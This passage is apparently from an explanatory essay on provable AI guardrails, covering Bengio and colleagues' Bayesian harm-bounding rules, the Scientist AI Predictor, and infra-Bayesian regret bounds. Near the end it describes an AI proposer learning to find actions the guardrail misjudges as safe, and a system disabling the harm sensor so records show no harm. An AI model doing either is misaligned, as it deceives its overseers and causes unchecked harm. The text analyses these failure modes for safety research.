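| D | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 2.8%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would approve the action. But if theory C is true, the chance of harm is 20%.

Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product. Here theory C has the largest product, 0.018, so the estimate is 20% and the guardrail blocks the action.

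The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that no two theories give the data the same probabilities, and that the true theory has a positive prior. Then, with probability 1 under the true theory, this estimate eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm. By Doob's theorem, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 under these assumptions. Once the true theory is the most probable, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and probability of harm only if it assigns harm a higher probability.

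This is the kind of guarantee statisticians use, because it holds with probability one under every theory with a positive prior. But the point at which it takes effect depends on the data, and nobody can tell when that point has passed.

If the observations depend on one another, the posterior probability of the true theory may not approach 1. For example, two theories might disagree only about the first observation. If that observation is misleading, later observations can't correct the error.

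A weaker result still holds. Under the true theory, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. This is because the reciprocal of that posterior never rises on average under the true theory. If the truth has a prior of 0.01, the reciprocal starts at 100. The chance that it ever rises twentyfold, to 2,000, is at most one in twenty, so the posterior stays above 0.0005 forever with a chance of at least 95%.

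The guardrail can therefore ignore theories whose posteriors are very low. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. In the table, the guardrail keeps A, B and C when α is 0.05, which gives an estimate of 0.2. Lowering α to 0.005 adds D and raises the estimate to 0.9.

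Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the truth's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ under the true theory, this estimate is at least the true chance of harm at every stage and in every situation. For fixed α and δ, the guarantee holds uniformly, from the first stage, over all theories with a prior above α/δ. But this class is small. If δ is 0.05 and α is 0.0005, it contains only theories with priors above 0.01, of which there are at most 99. To cover a theory with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and a great many far-fetched theories could then block an action.

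### Caution in a simulated game

The experiment in the same paper shows the trade-off between this caution and reward. A simulated agent chooses among ten slot machines whose average payouts depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. It starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible strings and learns from the payouts. If a payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with its safety. A game lasts at most 25 turns.

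With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the posterior. The rule for independent data was also very cautious, although the data in this game are not independent. For a 95% guarantee, the theorem requires an α below 1 in 20,480, at the cautious end of the range.

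Bengio and colleagues also tried a guardrail that knew the true theory. When it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, explosions were common, because limiting the risk of each action doesn't by itself limit the total risk. If 25 actions each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

### When the true theory is missing

Both theorems require a strong form of realizability, in which the exact truth has a positive prior. If the truth has zero prior, the posterior may settle on a false theory, as it did for misspecified models of a coin, and that theory may underestimate harm.

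Suppose a guardrail has only two theories, that a certain kind of action causes harm 1% of the time and that it does so 30% of the time, and gives them equal odds at the start. The true rate is 5%, and the guardrail's limit is 2%. Once it has data on 100 such actions by human operators, five of which caused harm, the odds are about 8 million to 1 in favour of the 1% theory. Under both cautious rules (the second with an α of 0.0005), the guardrail then estimates the risk of harm at 1%, so it approves an action that is more than twice as dangerous as its limit allows.

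Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems. They want bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents Scientist AI, a broader plan to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that can serve as a guardrail for other systems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for the plan's central component, the Predictor.

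The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is accelerating upwards, but would not record the acceleration itself as a fact. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A separate program withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of some specified harm too much.

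The paper explicitly assumes realizability, meaning that at least one causal model in the prior is correct. It defends this assumption on the grounds that the models can use language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific theory. This makes the assumption much more plausible than it would be for a short list of theories. But a prior this broad resembles Solomonoff's, which no program can compute, so the Predictor can only approximate the posterior.

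The paper's main theorem is about whether training will produce a dangerous approximation. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer. Training is partly random, and the theorem groups the possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It uses two numbers:

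- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R in each band, and so also on average over the bands.

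The difficult part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In their example, a chatbot can damage the mental health of 100 users only if a guardrail wrongly approves 100 of its replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. For C, they argue that nothing in training favours dangerous Predictors, because training never rewards answers for their effects.

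The chatbot figure depends heavily on independence, which the theorem does not assume. A network that misunderstood one kind of manipulation might wrongly approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the share of such networks could be close to 1%. The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors may be less rare if the relevant errors hardly affect the training loss. It also says that neither C nor R can be computed in practice, and that experiments could show that R is too large but not that it is small.

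The probability in this theorem is over training runs, with the data held fixed, so the theorem does not guarantee reaching the truth, either under the true process or under the prior. The inequality measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, so it does not need realizability. A Predictor that matched a mistaken posterior would therefore count as safe, even if the posterior put the risk of an action at 1% when it was really 5%.

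For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a simpler result. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail, then the trained system is safe in the limit. Both conditions are assumptions. Checking answers one at a time does not establish the second, because small effects could add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, together they would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

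### Planning for the worst member of a set

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is the main attempt to avoid assuming the usual form of realizability. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. It chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward, which is the plan's expected reward under the distribution in the set least favourable to it.

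Suppose digits arrive in pairs. The second digit is always 0, and the first follows no pattern that the agent can describe. Every ordinary hypothesis the agent considers gives probabilities for both digits, so all of them may be wrong about the first. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can require the second digit to be 0 and leave the first unspecified. That is enough for an agent rewarded for predicting the second digit.

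Learning from data needs a new rule, because conditioning each distribution separately can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose a machine may hear an alarm and must then continue or stop, and its hypothesis contains two distributions:

- Under the first, the alarm sounds with probability 0.1. The machine earns 1 if there is no alarm. If there is one, it earns 0 by continuing and 0.5 by stopping.
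- Under the second, the alarm always sounds, and the machine earns 0.8 by continuing and 0.5 by stopping.

Before the machine observes whether the alarm sounds, a plan to continue has an expected value of 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the distribution, and a plan to stop has an expected value of 0.95 or 0.5. The worst case is 0.8 for continuing and 0.5 for stopping, so the machine plans to continue. If it conditions each distribution separately once the alarm sounds, the worst case becomes 0 for continuing and 0.5 for stopping, so it switches to stopping.

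The infra-Bayesian rule, explained in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), prevents this by keeping a record of the reward from possibilities that the data have ruled out. In this example, the first distribution keeps a credit of 0.9 for the case without an alarm, and the reward after an alarm is weighted by 0.1. The worst cases are therefore still 0.8 and 0.5, and the machine continues as planned. The machine is consistent, but many people would not call it cautious, because it ignores an alarm after which continuing may earn nothing.

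Aryal and colleagues also built a working agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as repeated choices among slot machines. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. When each hypothesis contains a single distribution and the agent has a prior over the hypotheses, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

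### What the regret bounds prove

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove guarantees for agents that make T decisions in a row. A model assigns each action a set of distributions over outcomes. The model is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the chosen action. An adversary may pick a different member of the set each time after studying the agent's past behaviour. Regret here is T times the best reward that the true model guarantees per decision, minus the agent's expected total reward.

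The agent makes its forecasts by simulating a betting market with one bettor for each model, much like Vovk's sceptic. It chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. The bettor for a true model profits whenever the forecasts are far from that model's set. Since no bettor can win more than the total wealth, the forecasts can't be far off too often. With 1,000 models, the total error, measured in squared Hellinger distance, is at most about 12.2 with probability at least 99%, however many decisions the agent makes. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards.

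Good forecasts are not enough, because the agent must also choose actions that either earn well or help it tell the models apart. The general theorem is

regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + A + 2Tδ, where ε = √(B/T).

B bounds the total forecasting error, and A bounds the total excess optimism. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. D(ε) measures how much reward the agent may still be missing when its forecasts are within about ε of a model. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, and A and B grow slowly enough, regret grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per decision goes to zero.

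Appel and Kosoy obtain bounds of this kind for two classes of problem. The first is linear problems for which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had given weaker bounds. The second is problems with repeated episodes and finitely many states and actions. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their regret bound grows as H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

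These guarantees are uniform over a class of models, meaning they hold for every model in the class and every environment consistent with that model. In this they resemble the guarantees of formal learning theory, but they limit lost reward and don't promise that the agent will identify the truth. They still require some model in the class to be true. A model that allows every outcome is always true, but it guarantees only the reward the agent would get in the worst case.

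These guarantees are also far from practical use. Suppose there are ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and no episode can earn more than about 1. Ignoring the omitted factors, the formula gives an average regret below 0.1 only after about 40 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can match its √T rate in this setting.

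Low regret also doesn't rule out a catastrophe. In the general theorem, each reward is between 0 and 1, so a disastrous decision adds at most 1 to the total regret. The theorem also assumes that the agent can still choose from the same actions afterwards. An agent can therefore satisfy the bound while learning from disasters that the Bayesian guardrail was meant to prevent.

### Can anyone compute the posterior, or record the harm?

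The guardrail theorems assume exact posteriors, which usually take too much computation to calculate. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues suggested training neural networks to approximate them. But the cautious rules also require a search for theories that predict harm before each action, and finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior. A network's errors may also be systematic. If another AI system proposes the actions, it may learn to find those that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe.

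The 2026 paper responds that approximation errors do not by themselves give the Predictor a reason to steer the world. This addresses the worry that the Predictor will acquire goals of its own, but not the worry about ordinary mistakes. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the error may be large, but to set the right margin, developers need to know how far the network is from a posterior they can't calculate. The paper's accuracy argument assumes that this distance shrinks with more training, and harm from uncoordinated mistakes is outside the paper's scope.

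A network may also represent things that do not appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem by having the system explain its predictions in statements whose probabilities it must also estimate. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because some of what a network represents may be impossible to put into words.

Harm is hard to define as an event in the data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish the two theories. If a system disables the sensor that detects harm and then causes harm, the record shows no harm. This counts as evidence for the theory about records, so the guardrail becomes less likely to use the theory about actual harm.

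The 2024 paper gives a partial answer. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories as long as the records remain correct. If the theory about actual harm also treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt to tamper. This works only if that theory was on the list from the start and had enough prior probability.

In the 2026 version, developers describe the harm in ordinary language, and the Predictor's uncertainty is supposed to cover the different things they might have meant. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition robust enough to withstand a system optimizing against it would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but argue that the definition need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the Predictor's training. The guardrail still can't be expected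 to stop a harm that the definition leaves out.
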